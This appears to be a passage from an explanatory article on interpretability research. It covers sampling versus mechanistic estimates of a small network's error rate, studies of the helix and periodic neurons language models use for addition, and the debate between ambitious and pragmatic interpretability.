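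Sampling is hard to beat on the 432-weight network. Running the network on a thousand random sequences estimates its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points and takes roughly three million multiplications. A hundred thousand sequences reduce the error to 0.07 points. ARC says it would regard matching this as a major breakthrough. It suggests testing any method on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as success.

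Sampling is least reliable for rare events. A test on ten thousand random sequences would find no mistakes by the ten-weight network about 46% of the time, whereas estimating its error rate from its coefficients takes a few operations.

Such estimates also avoid the worst-case assumptions that made errors compound in the proofs of Gross and colleagues, but they give up the guarantee.

### How language models add

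Language models can easily do all the AlgZoo tasks, and they can also add. Researchers have no formula for the weights that do the adding, but they have found wave patterns inside the models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which each have six to eight billion parameters. They added pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively.

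Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the models' representation of a number with a straight line and four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. They call this shape a helix. To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a different sum and replaced its representation of the first number with the helix's version of the original one. This raised the original answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true representation and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the summary (5.16 against 6.65), so it misses something that matters for other tasks.

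The account of addition is the clock algorithm again, with periods that suit decimal numbers. For 27 + 38, the angles at period 10 are 7/10 and 8/10 of a turn. They add to 15/10, which is the same angle as 5/10 and gives the last digit of 65. The period-100 circle gives the rough size of the answer. In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring the two numbers together, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 create the helix for the sum, and later layers read it.

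The margins between scores show what each period contributes. If all four circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 4, an answer off by 1 would score 1.12, and an answer off by 10 would score 3.81. The short periods separate neighbouring numbers well, but only the period-100 circle separates numbers that differ by 10, such as 65 and 75. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the waves in GPT-J are larger for longer periods, which would widen the narrow margin between such numbers.

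*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had studied similar models and reached a very different conclusion. In Llama-3-8B, it found a circuit that reproduced 96% of the model's performance on simple arithmetic, with only about 200 important neurons in each of the middle and later layers. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raised the logit of 158 a little. The paper called this a "bag of heuristics" and argued that the model uses no single algorithm.

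The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. They chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as a match if the inputs that activated it most overlapped with the rule's by more than 60%. The 91% figure doesn't measure how much of the model's arithmetic these patterns explain.

The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron looks like a heuristic, such as one that responds to an even number plus an odd one, but the outputs within a group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on a circle, much as neurons with one frequency do in the cosine network. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy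 on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 shifted the model's predictions towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, as the margins above would suggest.

Feucht and colleagues mainly studied questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama-3.1-8B calculates 6 + 8 = 14 with the same decimal neurons that it uses for ordinary addition, and only later converts 14 into February. It represents the months as a circle but doesn't add modulo 12 by moving round it. When they transferred the relevant activity from the month question to an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Transferring activity from 6 + 8 to a month question made it answer February.

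Sometimes the model answered 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds here because the sums are always small. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

This finding limits what an exact theory of representations can explain. Karkada and colleagues can derive the circle of months from word statistics, and Llama does contain this circle, but it doesn't use it for the addition. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they studied only one model.

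### Whether to aim for full understanding

ARC released AlgZoo during a debate over whether interpretability research should aim to understand networks fully (the "ambitious" vision) or well enough for some practical purpose (the "pragmatic" vision). Supporters of the pragmatic vision judge methods by whether they serve that purpose.

Research on language models that add makes a good case for the pragmatic side. Feucht and colleagues changed Llama's answers in predictable ways without a formula for any of its weights, and they found 28 important neurons in a layer of about 14,000. AlgZoo strengthens the case, because years of work on toy networks have left 432 weights unexplained, and current models have billions. If difficulty grows roughly in proportion to size, full understanding will come too late to be useful, if it comes at all.

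ARC draws the opposite lesson from the same network. It argues that ambitious researchers have focused too much on partly understanding very complex models instead of fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can do AlgZoo's tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should be able to understand a network that does nothing else. On this view, the failure at 432 weights shows where the methods stop working, and the network is small enough for researchers to find out why.

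The pragmatic case for partial understanding is also weaker when the goal is to rule out rare and dangerous answers. The steering experiments worked only after Feucht and colleagues amplified the waves tenfold, which they take as a sign that the waves may not fully override the rest of the computation. This may not matter for changing an average answer, but a rare and dangerous one could come from the unexplained part of the computation, and neither sampling nor a circuit that works on typical inputs would reveal it.

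One reply is that practical work can be worth doing even if it doesn't rule out every failure, and that there are ways to estimate rare failures without a full explanation. ARC partly agrees. It expects that even partial success with mechanistic estimates could help estimate small probabilities, and it no longer treats human understanding as the goal. It wants algorithms that find and use a network's structure on their own, and describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability. Such an algorithm might predict how often a network fails without producing an explanation that people could follow.
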